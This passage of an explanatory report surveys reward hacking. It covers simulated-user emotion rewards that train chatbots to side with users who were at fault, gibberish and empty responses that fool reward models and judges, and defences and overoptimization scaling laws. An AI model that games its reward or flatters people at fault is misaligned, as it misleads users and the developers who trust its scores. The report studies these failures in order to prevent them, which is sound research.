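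A second problem is that an optimizer rewarded for raising predicted satisfaction could do so by persuading people to report higher incomes, even if every prediction were correct. When Powdthavee changed only the stated income in 2,000 people's profiles, Claude's predicted satisfaction rose by 0.154 points for each of the ten steps on the income scale. That is a sensible prediction about people who report higher incomes, but persuading someone to report a higher income would raise it by the same amount. None of these studies optimized against the predictions, so they show where a welfare model is inaccurate but not which errors an optimizer would exploit.

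### A simulated user with an emotion score

In *RLVER*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese technology company Tencent used estimated feelings as a reward to train chatbots. The chatbots talked with simulated users played by the language model DeepSeek-V3. Each simulated user has a persona, a troubling situation and a hidden intention, such as wanting advice or someone to listen.

After each chatbot reply, DeepSeek-V3 assesses what the reply was meant to convey, whether it suited the hidden intention and how the user would feel about it. It then raises or lowers an emotion score, which runs from 0 to 100, by up to 10 points. A user who starts at 40 needs at least six replies to reach 100. The new score affects what the user says next. The conversation ends when the score reaches 0 or 100, or when the turns run out. The reward is the final score divided by 100.

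The instructions define the score as how much the user enjoys and is engaged in the conversation, so it doesn't estimate how the user's life will go afterwards. Wang and colleagues cite evidence that the score correlates strongly with a standard questionnaire about relationships and with ratings of empathy.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with seven billion parameters, on 500 scenarios with two reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and GRPO. Some versions had to write out their reasoning before each reply. The emotional-support test used 100 new scenarios, and a second test used everyday chat.

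| Version | Average final emotion, support | Support conversations ending below 10 | Average final emotion, general chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 13.3 | 76% | 37.8 |
| PPO, no written reasoning | 61.7 | 23% | 53.4 |
| PPO, written reasoning | 79.2 | 9% | 62.1 |
| GRPO, no written reasoning | 68.3 | 10% | 49.2 |
| GRPO, written reasoning | 72.0 | 10% | 53.0 |

The best version came close to Google's much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 82.4 on emotional support. The smaller model's scores in other areas changed little, falling from 77.8 to 76.6 on a mathematics test and rising from 26.7 to 28.0 on a programming test.

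### Does a readable score prevent reward hacking?

Wang and colleagues claim that this design resists reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score in ways its developers did not intend. They call the emotion rewards "verifiable" because each change comes with written reasons, while an ordinary reward model gives only a number. They also expected that using a wide variety of simulated users would make any single trick less effective.

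Written reasons make errors easier to find, but they don't make the score correct. A program can check the answer to a sum without relying on anyone's opinion, but here the only judge of how the user feels is DeepSeek-V3, a learned language model that also plays the user.

The evidence against hacking is narrow. Wang and colleagues showed that the chatbots had not raised their scores simply by writing longer replies, and that praise and deeper empathy became more common and were followed by larger rises in emotion scores. But DeepSeek-V3 identified the strategies and supplied the emotion scores, and by default it also played the user in both training and testing. If it responds too favorably to certain phrases, all of these results would still look good.

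There are signs that it was. Versions that did not write out their reasoning tended toward stock reassurances such as "I'm here for you" and "You're not alone", yet they scored far higher than the original model. The researchers acknowledged that their standard simulated user might respond well to general encouragement that did not address its hidden intention. Its mood improved after 52.4% of supportive replies, compared with 33.1% for a stricter version of the simulated user.

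With the stricter user, the best chatbot's score fell from 79.2 to 59.6. The researchers did not report the untrained model's score on this test, so it is unclear how much of the improvement remained. A chatbot trained with the stricter user did worse, scoring 44.7 with that same user. Wang and colleagues suggest that a reserved user gives a weak model too little feedback to learn from.

Zhan, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) found in *Discourse Diversity in Multi-Turn Empathic Dialogue* that language models reuse a supportive tactic in the next turn at nearly twice the human rate. A more direct remedy, adding a reward for new tactics, reduced this repetition by 26.3% in a four-billion-parameter model.

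### Other simulators and human raters

A year later, *Dual-Loop Self-Evolution via Verifiable Emotion Feedback for Multi-Turn Empathetic Dialogue* (Wei, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) provided better evidence. It repeated RLVER's method on a newer model, Qwen3-8B, and checked the result with judges not used in training. Three people also rated conversations from 100 scenarios without knowing which chatbot had produced them.

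One of the automatic checks was *EIBench* (2026), a test whose simulated users have separate scores for anger and trust. Under its instructions, a single nice line should not change either score much. Wei and colleagues also tried a variant of the training in which the simulated users differed more in how openly they talked, how upset they were and how readily they trusted the chatbot.

| Measure | Before training | RLVER's method | More varied users |
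|---|---|---|---|
| Final emotion, RLVER's support test | 53.9 | 72.0 | 69.4 |
| EIBench | −22.4 | −9.8 | −40.6 |
| Human rating, 0 to 4 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 2.7 |

The improvement from RLVER's method was therefore not just an artifact of one simulator. The results for the variant, which added variety to the simulated users, are harder to interpret. Its emotion score rose by more than 15 points while its EIBench score fell sharply, which would be overoptimization if EIBench were the gold score. But the human raters preferred the variant to the untrained model, so EIBench may have been misleading.

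The human raters only read the conversations, and the user in each was still a language model. The raters could judge whether a reply seemed kind and useful, but not whether it had made anyone feel better.

Wei and colleagues also describe a conversation in which an illustrator complains that her partner dismisses her work. The chatbot trained with RLVER's method agrees that he ignored her by choice and joins in insulting him. Her emotion score falls from 40 to 10. The simulator penalizes this bad reply, so it is not reward hacking.

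### Users who want to hear they did nothing wrong

Some bad replies do earn a reward. In 66 of RLVER's 500 training scenarios, the user wants the chatbot to agree that they were not at fault, and in another 57 the user wants sincere praise, for a combined 24.6%. The user's intention is hidden from the chatbot, so it has to guess which users want agreement or praise.

Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, varied the share of these validation-seeking users from 0% to 50%. They used RLVER's scenarios and the same starting model, but a different language model, Qwen3.6, played the user. They then gave the trained chatbots 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged half of the posters to be at fault.

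Before training, the model told 34% of the people at fault that they had done nothing wrong. Training without validation-seeking users left this figure almost unchanged, but each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of such users raised it by 3 to 4 points. The chatbots became more likely to agree with people in general, since they also sided more often with those who were not at fault and distinguished the two groups as well as before.

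A chatbot that cannot tell which users want validation can get more reward by siding with all of them, even if most would prefer that it didn't. Suppose that siding with a user raises the reward by 0.30 for the quarter who want validation and lowers it by 0.05 for everyone else. Siding with everyone then changes the average reward by 0.25 × 0.30 − 0.75 × 0.05, or about +0.04.

Asking for honesty barely helped. Undeserved support for people at fault rose 11 points when they asked to be told if they were wrong, compared with 13 when they didn't. When Zhang and colleagues gave the chatbot each user's goal during training, it sided with at least 96% of users who wanted validation, whether or not they were at fault, and became stricter with most others.

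This is target error, because the simulated users reacted as their instructions said they should. Zhang and colleagues also tried replacing the emotion score with Qwen3.6's rating of the whole conversation, made without seeing the user's goal, but this reduced the effect only modestly. Among chatbots that training had moved equally far, as measured by KL divergence, those trained with more validation-seeking users gave more undeserved support, so a KL penalty alone would not have specifically targeted this harm. Standard tests of flattery and empathy mostly failed to detect the undeserved support.

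The effect also appears in models that other teams released. The GRPO version of RLVER sided with people at fault who had asked for honesty 3 to 6 points more often than its starting model did. For Kardia-R1, another empathetic model, the rate rose from 30% to 64%. These models differ from their starting models in several ways, so the comparison can't show that validation-seeking users caused the change. Zhang and colleagues' own experiment can show this, but only for simulated users.

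### Simulated users and real people

Real people may react differently from a language model playing a person. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on 165 tasks. The simulated users were too cooperative, showed too little frustration and gave more positive feedback than the people did. A simulated user's emotion score could therefore rise more easily than a person's mood would.

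Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained assistants with different simulated users, then had 283 people talk to the assistants and choose between them. When the simulated user was a role-playing language model, people preferred the trained assistant to the untrained one only 50.6% of the time, which is no detectable improvement, even though the assistant's reward had risen during training. When the simulator had learned from real users' messages, people preferred the trained assistant 58.1% of the time.

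RLVER's simulated users also come from a role-playing language model, so the result is a reason for caution about its scores. It doesn't test RLVER directly, because Suh and colleagues rewarded general helpfulness instead of emotion and trained a smaller assistant. Making the role-play more realistic, for example by telling the simulated user to be impatient, also improved results on a separate benchmark, though less than learning from real messages did. Using a larger role-playing model brought no clear further gain.

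*MIMESIS* (2026) likewise reports that assistants trained with a nine-billion-parameter simulator, which had itself been trained partly on human conversations, did better than assistants trained with GPT-5.5. This was true with all nine simulated users not used in their training, but those users were also language models.

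## The inputs that reward models score highest

Chatbots trained on simulated users' emotions learned to get higher scores, but nobody searched for the highest-scoring possible reply. Yudkowsky's objection is about that reply, because a powerful enough optimizer might find it. A computer can check every one-word reply. There are far too many longer replies to check them all, but researchers can search for high-scoring ones and read them.

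### Every possible one-word answer

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A token is a word, part of a word or symbol that a language model handles as a single unit. The vocabularies contained about 128,000 tokens for models built from Meta's Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built from Google's Gemma 2. They included emoji, punctuation and scraps of computer code, so a model could rank nonsense first. Nine of the models were in the top twenty on RewardBench, a public leaderboard for reward models, and the tenth was the best two-billion-parameter model.

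| Reward model | Some of its highest-scoring answers |
|---|---|
| GRM, from Gemma 2 (2 billion parameters) | love, felicity, sonder, wonder, hope, bliss, joy |
| GRM, from Llama 3.2 (3 billion) | freedom, love, life, connection, imagination, opportunity |
| Skywork, from Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | life, love, disputed, opinion, imagination, inspiration |
| GRM, from Llama 3 (8 billion) | love, a marker for the end of a text, subjective, life, exists, a programming term |

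For nine of the ten models, almost all of the top twenty answers are words a person might give. Even the strangest, "sonder", is a good answer. The writer John Koenig coined it in 2012 for the realization that every passer-by has a life as vivid as one's own.

The last model in the table, which ranked 17th on RewardBench, is the exception. It gave its second-highest score to an end-of-text marker, which amounts to no answer, and its top twenty also included three programming terms. This is a small-scale boundary error.

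The three GRM models have the same developer but score tokens differently. The smallest scored words for feelings highest, while the next larger one scored words for freedom and opportunity highest. Their lowest-scoring tokens differed even more. In the smallest model these were slurs and words for violence, and in the next they were mostly fragments of code. Across all ten models, those with similar RewardBench ranks tended to score tokens similarly. Models built on the same pretrained model had somewhat more similar scores even after controlling for rank, so part of how a reward model scores tokens seems to come from its pretrained model.

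People also disagree about the greatest thing ever, so Christian and colleagues compared the models' rankings with those from EloEverything, a website where visitors choose which of two things they rank higher. The site had collected 1.8 million choices among about 7,500 things, people and concepts. The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average τ was 0.55 between two models and 0.29 between a model and the website's users. Ignoring ties, two models agreed on the order of about 78% of pairs on average, while a model and the users agreed on about 65%.

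Five models ranked "Unconditional love" first. The users' favorite was "Universe", which the models ranked around 320th. The model with the programming terms chose "Sports bra" from a list that people had written. Few people would call that the greatest thing ever. Still, a low τ doesn't prove that a model is wrong, because the website's users are not a representative sample and the website asked a slightly different question.

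### Rewording, common words and groups of people

Changing "greatest" to "best" made little difference to the scores. Many tokens scored badly both on this question and when the prompt asked for the worst thing ever, so the second question did not simply reverse the scores. A few tokens, including "sonder", "depends" and "impossible", scored well on both. "Depends" is a reasonable answer to either question, but "sonder" is a strange answer to the second.

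When the question was positive, most models distinguished more sharply among pleasant words than among unpleasant ones. The negative question reversed this pattern on average, but in only five of the ten models. Raters are usually asked which answer is better, not which is worse, and Christian and colleagues suspect this leaves reward models less sensitive to differences between bad answers. The comparison with EloEverything fits this suspicion. Agreement with people was weak among the 100 things that people ranked highest (τ of 0.19) and weaker still among the 100 they ranked lowest (0.08). People ranked the Holocaust last, but most models ranked it substantially higher.

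The models also tended to score common words higher. All ten did so when the question asked for the best thing, eight when it asked for the greatest and seven when it asked for the worst. This is partly because pleasant words are more common in English. After the researchers controlled for that, the effect remained in two models for the best thing, five for the greatest and eight for the worst. A thing isn't better because its name is common, so this preference is probably left over from pretraining.

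A more harmful error was that several models gave very low scores to words for Black people and gay people. EloEverything's users ranked "Black people" around 203rd, and the models ranked it around 6,591st. In a separate search, the word "Jews" turned up in some of the lowest-scoring answers to both the "greatest" and the "worst" question. A model that rated the group negatively would have scored the word highly as the worst thing ever, so this one was apparently penalizing any mention of it. Christian and colleagues suggest that such words appear disproportionately in the examples that raters reject as unsafe. An optimizer using these scores would learn to avoid mentioning the groups at all, so the scores would be a poor guide to human welfare.

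### From words to sentences

Checking every possible answer quickly becomes impossible as answers get longer. With 256,000 tokens, there are about 1.7 × 10^16 three-token answers, which would take more than 500 years to score at a million per second. Christian and colleagues therefore used a search that starts from filler text and repeatedly swaps tokens, guided by the gradient of the score. They ran it on the smallest model.

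The highest-scoring three-token answer found for the "greatest" question was "LIFE", preceded by a bold-type symbol and followed by a full stop. It scored 9.4, compared with 4.6 for the best single token, "LOVE". Under the usual comparison formula, that gap implies that people would prefer the decorated "LIFE" to "LOVE" more than 99% of the time, but few people would have so strong a preference because of a full stop.

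When the researchers dropped the words "in one word" and searched for longer answers, the grammar began to break down. One high-scoring answer about the best thing ever praised authentic love and ended "Keep it imperfections beautiful Cheers friend!" An answer about the worst thing ever ended "This famous response WINS!" Both are still recognizably on topic, although the second seems to have gained points by praising itself. The search could also get stuck on a fairly high-scoring answer, so higher-scoring ones probably exist.

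### Gibberish that outscores GPT-5

In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) used a stronger search and found high-scoring answers with no meaning. They attacked a later Skywork reward model built from the same Llama 3.1 model as the one that had put "life" and "love" first. This later version ranked first on RewardBench 2, a deliberately difficult benchmark in which many items require a reward model to score one good answer above three worse ones.

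Zhang and colleagues trained a second language model to earn high scores from this reward model. Language models normally write readable text, which would have limited the search to ordinary language, so the researchers replaced each token the second model produced with another according to a fixed rule. The reward model saw only the scrambled text. In one version, the two models had different vocabularies, and the researchers decoded the second model's token numbers with the reward model's vocabulary. In the other, the models shared a vocabulary, and the rule was a random shuffle of it. The second model learned only from the scores, and the researchers turned off the KL penalty.

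They trained it on 10,000 real requests to chatbots and tested it on 100 new ones, with eight answers to each. They repeated the experiment on a Skywork model built from Qwen3, a Chinese language model.

| Source of the answers | Average score, Llama-based model | Answers that beat GPT-5's | Average score, Qwen-based model | Answers that beat GPT-5's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 17.48 | | 8.12 | |
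| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% | −7.94 | 1% |
| Search, mismatched vocabularies | 33.64 | 97.6% | 16.86 | 97.9% |
| Search, shuffled vocabulary | 43.78 | 100% | 14.81 | 92.9% |

One request was for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog. The answer the search found repeated a few programming terms among fragments of several languages and scored 43.75. GPT-5's story scored 30.63.

If these scores follow the usual comparison formula, the average gap of 26.3 points between the shuffled gibberish and GPT-5's answers implies odds of about 260 billion to one that a person would prefer the gibberish. This is an almost pure case of boundary error, since nobody labelling the training data would have wanted such answers. Unlike Yudkowsky's molecular smiley, which looks something like a smile, the gibberish doesn't resemble a good answer, so in that respect the error is worse.

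### Why the random tokens matter

The reward model gives nearly all gibberish low scores, and only a search finds the rare strings that it scores highly. None of the 800 strings of random tokens outscored GPT-5's answer on the Llama-based model. The attacking model's scrambled answers did even worse before training, averaging −18.15. So the reward model does not simply break down on anything unlike normal text.

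A developer who tested the model on a few hundred random strings would have seen low scores and been wrongly reassured. The experiment allowed strings of up to 2,048 tokens, and there are more than 10^10,000 possible strings of that length, so a random sample gives almost no information about the highest score. Yudkowsky's molecular smileys would also come from a search, since almost every random arrangement of atoms would score low.

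The errors also depended on the whole string. When Zhang and colleagues cut short the answers from the first version of the attack, the shortened answers scored lower on average than GPT-5's at every length up to 1,792 tokens. The average was about 7 at 1,792 tokens, and the last 256 tokens raised it to more than 30, so a check on the opening of such an answer would have missed the problem.

Christian's sensible words and Zhang's gibberish don't contradict each other. A search over single tokens has a few hundred thousand candidates, many of them words whose meaning the model learned from an enormous amount of writing. A search over unrestricted strings has vastly more candidates, and nearly all of them are unlike anything that raters compared. The two experiments also used different models and search methods, so length alone may not explain the contrast. But Christian's ungrammatical sentences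 fall between the sensible words and the gibberish, which suggests that answers get worse as the search becomes less restricted.

Ordinary chatbot training is unlikely to produce this gibberish. Suppose, for illustration, that the starting model gives a gibberish answer a log-probability 5,000 nats lower than a good one, or about 2.4 nats lower per token. A 26.3-point reward advantage outweighs that only if the KL penalty's weight β is below about 26.3/5,000, or 0.005. Even with no penalty, training can't reinforce gibberish that the model never writes. Zhang and colleagues needed the scrambling to get around this. Their result shows what an optimizer could find if nothing kept it close to human language, as would be the case for a machine that rearranges the physical world.

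### Graders that check each step

Some errors are much closer to normal writing. Process reward models grade each step of a written solution, which developers hope is more reliable than judging the whole answer. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested three such models for mathematics, two from Skywork with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters and one from the Qwen family with 7 billion.

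When no search was used, rewording a solution hardly changed the two larger graders' scores, but these graders were less reliable at detecting bad reasoning. Inserting a false assumption lowered the Qwen grader's score by an average of 0.78 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the larger Skywork grader's by only 0.15.

The researchers then searched for a string of 100 tokens that would raise the scores of flawed solutions, and tried it on eight solutions to new problems. It raised the small Skywork grader's average score from 0.31 to 0.92. The larger Skywork grader's average rose only from 0.32 to 0.38, and the Qwen grader's fell slightly. These averages are rough because there were so few solutions, but the search clearly worked less well on the larger graders.

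Despite that resistance, the Qwen grader was vulnerable to a different search. Tiwari and colleagues used its scores to train a small language model on difficult competition problems. Within 100 steps, the model was getting perfect scores but no correct answers. It responded to every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." and then stopped. The grader is designed to find the first mistake, and this sentence contains none. This is a target error because the grader correctly detected no mistake, but the developers wanted a solution.

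Training on the small Skywork grader produced elaborate solutions that scored above 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded about 4%. This grader is supposed to estimate the chance that a solution will succeed, so its high scores were boundary errors. On new problems, training had raised the average score from 0.246 to 0.641, but rewording the solutions reduced it to 0.472, so style accounted for about 43% of the gain. The rest wasn't necessarily better reasoning, since nearly all the answers were still wrong. The experiment shows that scores can rise without any improvement. It doesn't show that training destroyed an ability the small model had, because the model may never have been able to solve such hard problems.

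### Judges that accept a colon

A language-model judge would presumably recognize Zhang's gibberish if asked whether it made sense, but judges also make simple mistakes. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found one by accident when a training run collapsed. Their model had started answering with short phrases such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", and the judge kept marking them correct.

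The judge received a question, the correct answer and the model's response, and only had to decide whether the response matched the correct answer. Zhao and colleagues tried ten empty responses, including a blank space, a colon and "Solution" in several languages, on five sets of questions. They also measured how accurately the judges graded ordinary responses on the VerifyBench benchmark.

| Judge | Accuracy on ordinary responses | Empty responses accepted, average | Empty responses accepted, worst case |
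|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 95.7% | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.0% | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| GPT-4o | 94.2% | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion parameters | 94.3% | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 89.1% | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Zhao's retrained judge, 7 billion parameters | 94.5% | 0.1% | 2.9% |

These judges are now old, and current ones may well reject a response that is only a colon. The more lasting lesson is that a judge's accuracy on ordinary responses was a poor predictor of whether it would accept empty ones. GPT-4o and the large Qwen model were almost equally accurate, but the Qwen model accepted empty responses more than four times as often.

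Larger models were not reliably harder to fool either. Within the Qwen family, the smallest model accepted the fewest empty responses but was a very poor judge. Among the useful models, those with 7 to 14 billion parameters were harder to fool than those with 32 or 72 billion. Asking a judge to reason first and taking a majority vote of five verdicts reduced the large model's average error from 66.8% to 50.9%, but raised the 7-billion-parameter model's from 12.6% to 40.4%.

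Leaving the question out of the prompt worked much better on mathematics. On one set of school arithmetic problems, the large model's error rate fell from 87.6% to zero. Perhaps a strong judge that is given the question solves it, finds that its own solution matches the correct answer, and accepts the response without properly checking it. That would also explain why larger judges sometimes did worse.

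Ordinary training can easily produce these phrases, unlike Zhang's gibberish. Many good answers begin with "Solution", so a model only has to stop early. In Zhao's experiment, the phrases ruined a training run, and the researchers noticed because the answers had shrunk to fewer than 30 tokens. An undeserved high score would have been harder to spot if the phrase had come with a long, plausible answer.

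### Training reward models on their own mistakes

Zhao and colleagues repaired their judge by adding 20,000 examples to its original 160,000. Each new example was the opening sentence of a solution, labeled "no". None contained any of the ten test responses, so the judge had learned something more general than a list of banned phrases. But the examples and the tests were similar, and the researchers found them only because the weakness had already appeared during training.

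In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), researchers at Nvidia and Georgia Tech, present *Adv-RM*, a method for finding a reward model's weaknesses before it is used in training. They trained a language model to write answers that one reward model scores highly and a second scores very badly. Such strong disagreement suggests that the first model is wrong. Nobody has to read each answer, which partly solves the labelling problem that adversarial training has outside image recognition. In a test with a trusted gold score, disagreement was almost unrelated to the quality of ordinary answers (a correlation of −0.05) but was a good sign of low quality in the answers found by the search (−0.70).

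The search worked on three leading reward models. Human judges agreed that the reward model had scored the worse answer higher in 100% of sampled cases for a 27-billion-parameter Skywork model, 83% for Nvidia's 70-billion-parameter model and 79% for its 340-billion-parameter one. The Skywork model gave high scores to answers that merely repeated the question, the smaller Nvidia model to long texts with nonsense in the middle, and the larger Nvidia model to answers without punctuation. The largest model still made such errors, although it has more than 40 times as many parameters as the one Zhang attacked. Training a chatbot for too long on the same reward models, without a deliberate search, produced successful attacks only 18% to 24% of the time.

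Bukharin and colleagues then added about 1,000 of these bad answers to a reward model's training data, each paired with an ordinary answer labeled as better. After two rounds of searching and retraining, their search no longer found successful attacks. Chatbots trained with the new reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as those trained with the usual kind. The reward model's score on RewardBench rose only from 83.3% to 84.0%, which reflected almost none of this benefit.

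The method cannot find a mistake that both reward models share, and it took about three times as much computation as the usual training. In the test with a gold score, the best chatbot was only slightly better than before, so the method mostly slowed deterioration. Adding many more than 1,000 examples made results worse, probably because the examples were too alike.

Other defenses work on the reward model's internal state. The final layer of a typical reward model calculates the score as r = w · h, where h is a list of numbers representing the answer and w is a list of weights. *HARVE* (2026) identifies directions in h that distinguish answers that exploit the reward model from good ones, then removes the part of w that points along them. For a single direction u of length 1, the new weights are

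w′ = w − (w · u)u,

so moving an answer along u no longer changes its score. This requires no retraining, and it made eight reward models more robust on a test of 1,203 pairs of good and exploitative answers while preserving their general ability. It can only remove directions that somebody has examples of.

In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained one model to exploit a reward model and another to recognize the exploits from the reward model's internal state. A model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks also became more flattering, although it had not been rewarded for flattery. A detector trained on a single kind of task also helped suppress exploits in others. This is encouraging because a defense against a powerful optimizer would have to work on exploits that no developer had seen.

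Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, tested more directly whether protection against one attack extends to others. They took 100 prompts from RewardBench 2 for which their reward models ranked the answers correctly, then edited the bad answers until one outscored the good answer or the search reached 512 steps.

| Attack on the reward model | Success without adversarial training | Success with four kinds combined |
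|---|---|---|
| Small changes to letters and words | 93.3% | 62.7% |
| Token swaps guided by the gradient | 95.3% | 64.7% |
| Swaps for words that fit the context | 99.3% | 97.0% |
| Inserting an unrelated sentence into a good answer | 2.3% | 0.03% |

The combined training helped least against natural-looking word swaps, although it raised the average number of steps these attacks needed from 49 to 83. The 97% figure may overstate the problem because Tamber and colleagues counted a success whenever the edited answer got the higher score, and dozens of sensible word changes could sometimes turn a bad answer into a good one.

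The defended reward models were also better for training chatbots. Another language model, Gemini 3 Flash, rated chatbots trained on them better in about 46% of comparisons and chatbots trained on undefended reward models better in 39% to 43%, with ties in the rest. The chatbots trained on defended models also stayed closer to their starting model. The gains were modest, and the grader was itself a learned judge.

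All of these defenses start from errors that a search has already found. Bukharin's search was limited to readable language, so it would never have found Zhang's gibberish. Zhang and colleagues left adversarial training on their gibberish strings for future work, so nobody yet knows whether a reward model that learned to reject them would give its highest score to sensible text or to different gibberish.

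## How far a reward model can be optimized before quality falls

A reward model that gives its highest scores to gibberish can still be useful if developers stop optimizing long before they reach the gibberish. To find out how early to stop, researchers compare the proxy score, which optimization raises, with the gold score, a more trusted measure used only for checking. Usually both rise at first, but with overoptimization the gold score starts to fall.

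### Summaries that ended in "pls halp"

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports an early measurement that used people's judgements as the gold standard. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained a reward model on people's choices between summaries of Reddit posts, then used reinforcement learning with a KL penalty to train language models to write summaries that scored higher. They varied the strength of the penalty to produce models at different distances from the starting model. People then compared each model's summaries with those the posters had written.

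A little optimization improved the summaries. With more optimization, people liked them much less than the reward model predicted, and eventually its scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences. At a KL divergence of about 250 nats, the summaries had turned into strange complaints. In one, a landlord "stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair". Summaries of unrelated posts shared the same triple question marks and demand to change somebody's behavior, and several ended in "pls halp". They were much worse than Meta's unnecessary goodbyes, but far from meaningless, since they were still roughly about the right post.

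The reward model behind these summaries had 1.3 billion parameters. A later reward model of the same size did well on ordinary summaries. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the later model scored the correct version higher 92.9% of the time.

A learned model of human judgement was a better target than simple formulas, although both eventually failed. With ROUGE, an older measure that counts the words a summary shares with a reference summary, quality peaked after less optimization and at a much lower level.

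### A large reward model in place of people

Collecting enough human judgements to map the whole curve would have been very expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead replaced human judges with a 6-billion-parameter reward model and treated its score as the gold score. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as better. They then trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on most of these labels, and optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against each proxy.

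*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that the gold model is usually much larger than the proxies because human preferences are too complex for a network of limited size to capture completely. The difference in size imitates this limitation.

One of Gao's test questions was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Best-of-10 sampling with a small proxy selected "A sponge". Best-of-100 selected a description of a tornado, which the proxy scored at 0.90 and the gold model at −0.34. Results for single questions varied erratically like this, but the averages over many questions followed smooth curves.

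### The two curves and their peaks

Gao and colleagues described the curves in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. They set the starting model's average gold score to zero and fitted these formulas, where a and b are positive numbers that depend on the proxy:

- Best-of-n: gold score = d(a − b·d)
- Reinforcement learning: gold score = d(a − b·ln d)

A larger a means faster early improvement, and a larger b means the improvement runs out sooner. The researchers found both formulas by trial and error, but the one for best-of-n, chosen using results up to n = 1,000, then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

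For best-of-n, the slope of the curve is a − 2b·d, so the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b), where it is a²/(4b). The whole gain disappears at d = a/b, which is twice the peak distance and, because d is the square root of the KL divergence, four times as many nats.

Suppose a = 1 and b = 0.2. The peak is then at d = 2.5, or 6.25 nats, which corresponds to about best-of-1,400.

| Responses to choose from | KL divergence (nats) | d | Gold score |
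|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.79 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| About 1,400 | 6.25 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| About 200 billion | 25 | 5.00 | 0 |

In this invented case, choosing from just six responses gives almost two-thirds of the peak gain. The decline after the peak is also slow. Best-of-60,000 keeps 93% of the peak gain, and drawing 200 billion responses to one question is impractical. It is therefore fairly hard to over-optimize badly with best-of-n, mainly because each further nat requires nearly three times as many responses.

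For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b·ln d − b, so the peak is at d = exp(a/b − 1), where the gold score is b·d. With a = 1 and b = 0.4, the peak is at d = 4.5, or about 20 nats, with a gold score of 1.8. The gain disappears at d = exp(a/b), which is about 12.2, or 148 nats. Reinforcement learning can reach such distances, as it did for the summaries at 250 nats.

Developers can't treat these numbers as a universal safety limit, because reinforcement learning used far more divergence than best-of-n to achieve the same improvement. Some changes to a model's wording increase divergence without affecting either score, while a small, well-targeted change can have a large effect. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead of against d, the two methods looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak gold score.

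### Why the gold score falls instead of leveling off

Random error in the proxy would not be enough to produce a fall. Suppose each proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed. Choosing responses with high proxy scores then selects partly for quality and partly for lucky noise. The share of any rise in the proxy score that is real is

variance of gold score / (variance of gold score + variance of noise).

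If the two variances are equal, only half of each extra point of reward is a real gain in quality, but optimization never makes the results worse.

Quality falls only if the proxy's errors grow as responses become less like those in the training data. For example, if longer answers were better throughout the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. Gao and colleagues thought such errors, which this report calls boundary errors, were mostly responsible for the b term. The experiment had no target error, because the gold model supplied all the labels and was also the standard for judging the results.

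### The effects of size, data and the KL penalty

Larger proxies could be optimized further before the gold score fell. As proxy size increased, b fell smoothly for both methods, while a stayed about the same for reinforcement learning. Even a small drop in b can move the peak a long way because b appears in an exponent. In the invented example, reducing b from 0.4 to 0.3 moves the peak from about 20 nats to 106 and raises the gold score there from 1.8 to 3.1.

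More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size were hardly better than chance. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons made no difference to the gold score, whereas training on 8,000 different comparisons produced a much better proxy. Stiennon and colleagues had found steadier gains when they measured accuracy on human choices between summaries. Doubling the reward model's size added about 1.8% to its accuracy, and doubling the data added about 1.1%.

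Gao and colleagues also compared two sizes of the model being optimized, 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger one started with better answers and gained less from optimization, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. This is mildly reassuring, since one might expect a more capable model to find the proxy's errors sooner. But the comparison covers only two sizes, both very small by current standards.

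The KL penalty kept the optimized model closer to its starting point, but at any given distance the gold score was no higher than without the penalty. Stopping training early would have given the same protection. Gao and colleagues warned that this result might depend on their training settings.

### Training without a separate reward model

Some newer methods omit the reward model, which might seem to remove the thing that optimization exploits. The best known is direct preference optimization, or DPO. It takes the formula for the best possible model under a KL penalty of weight β and solves it for the score r:

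r = β · ln(new probability / old probability) + a constant.

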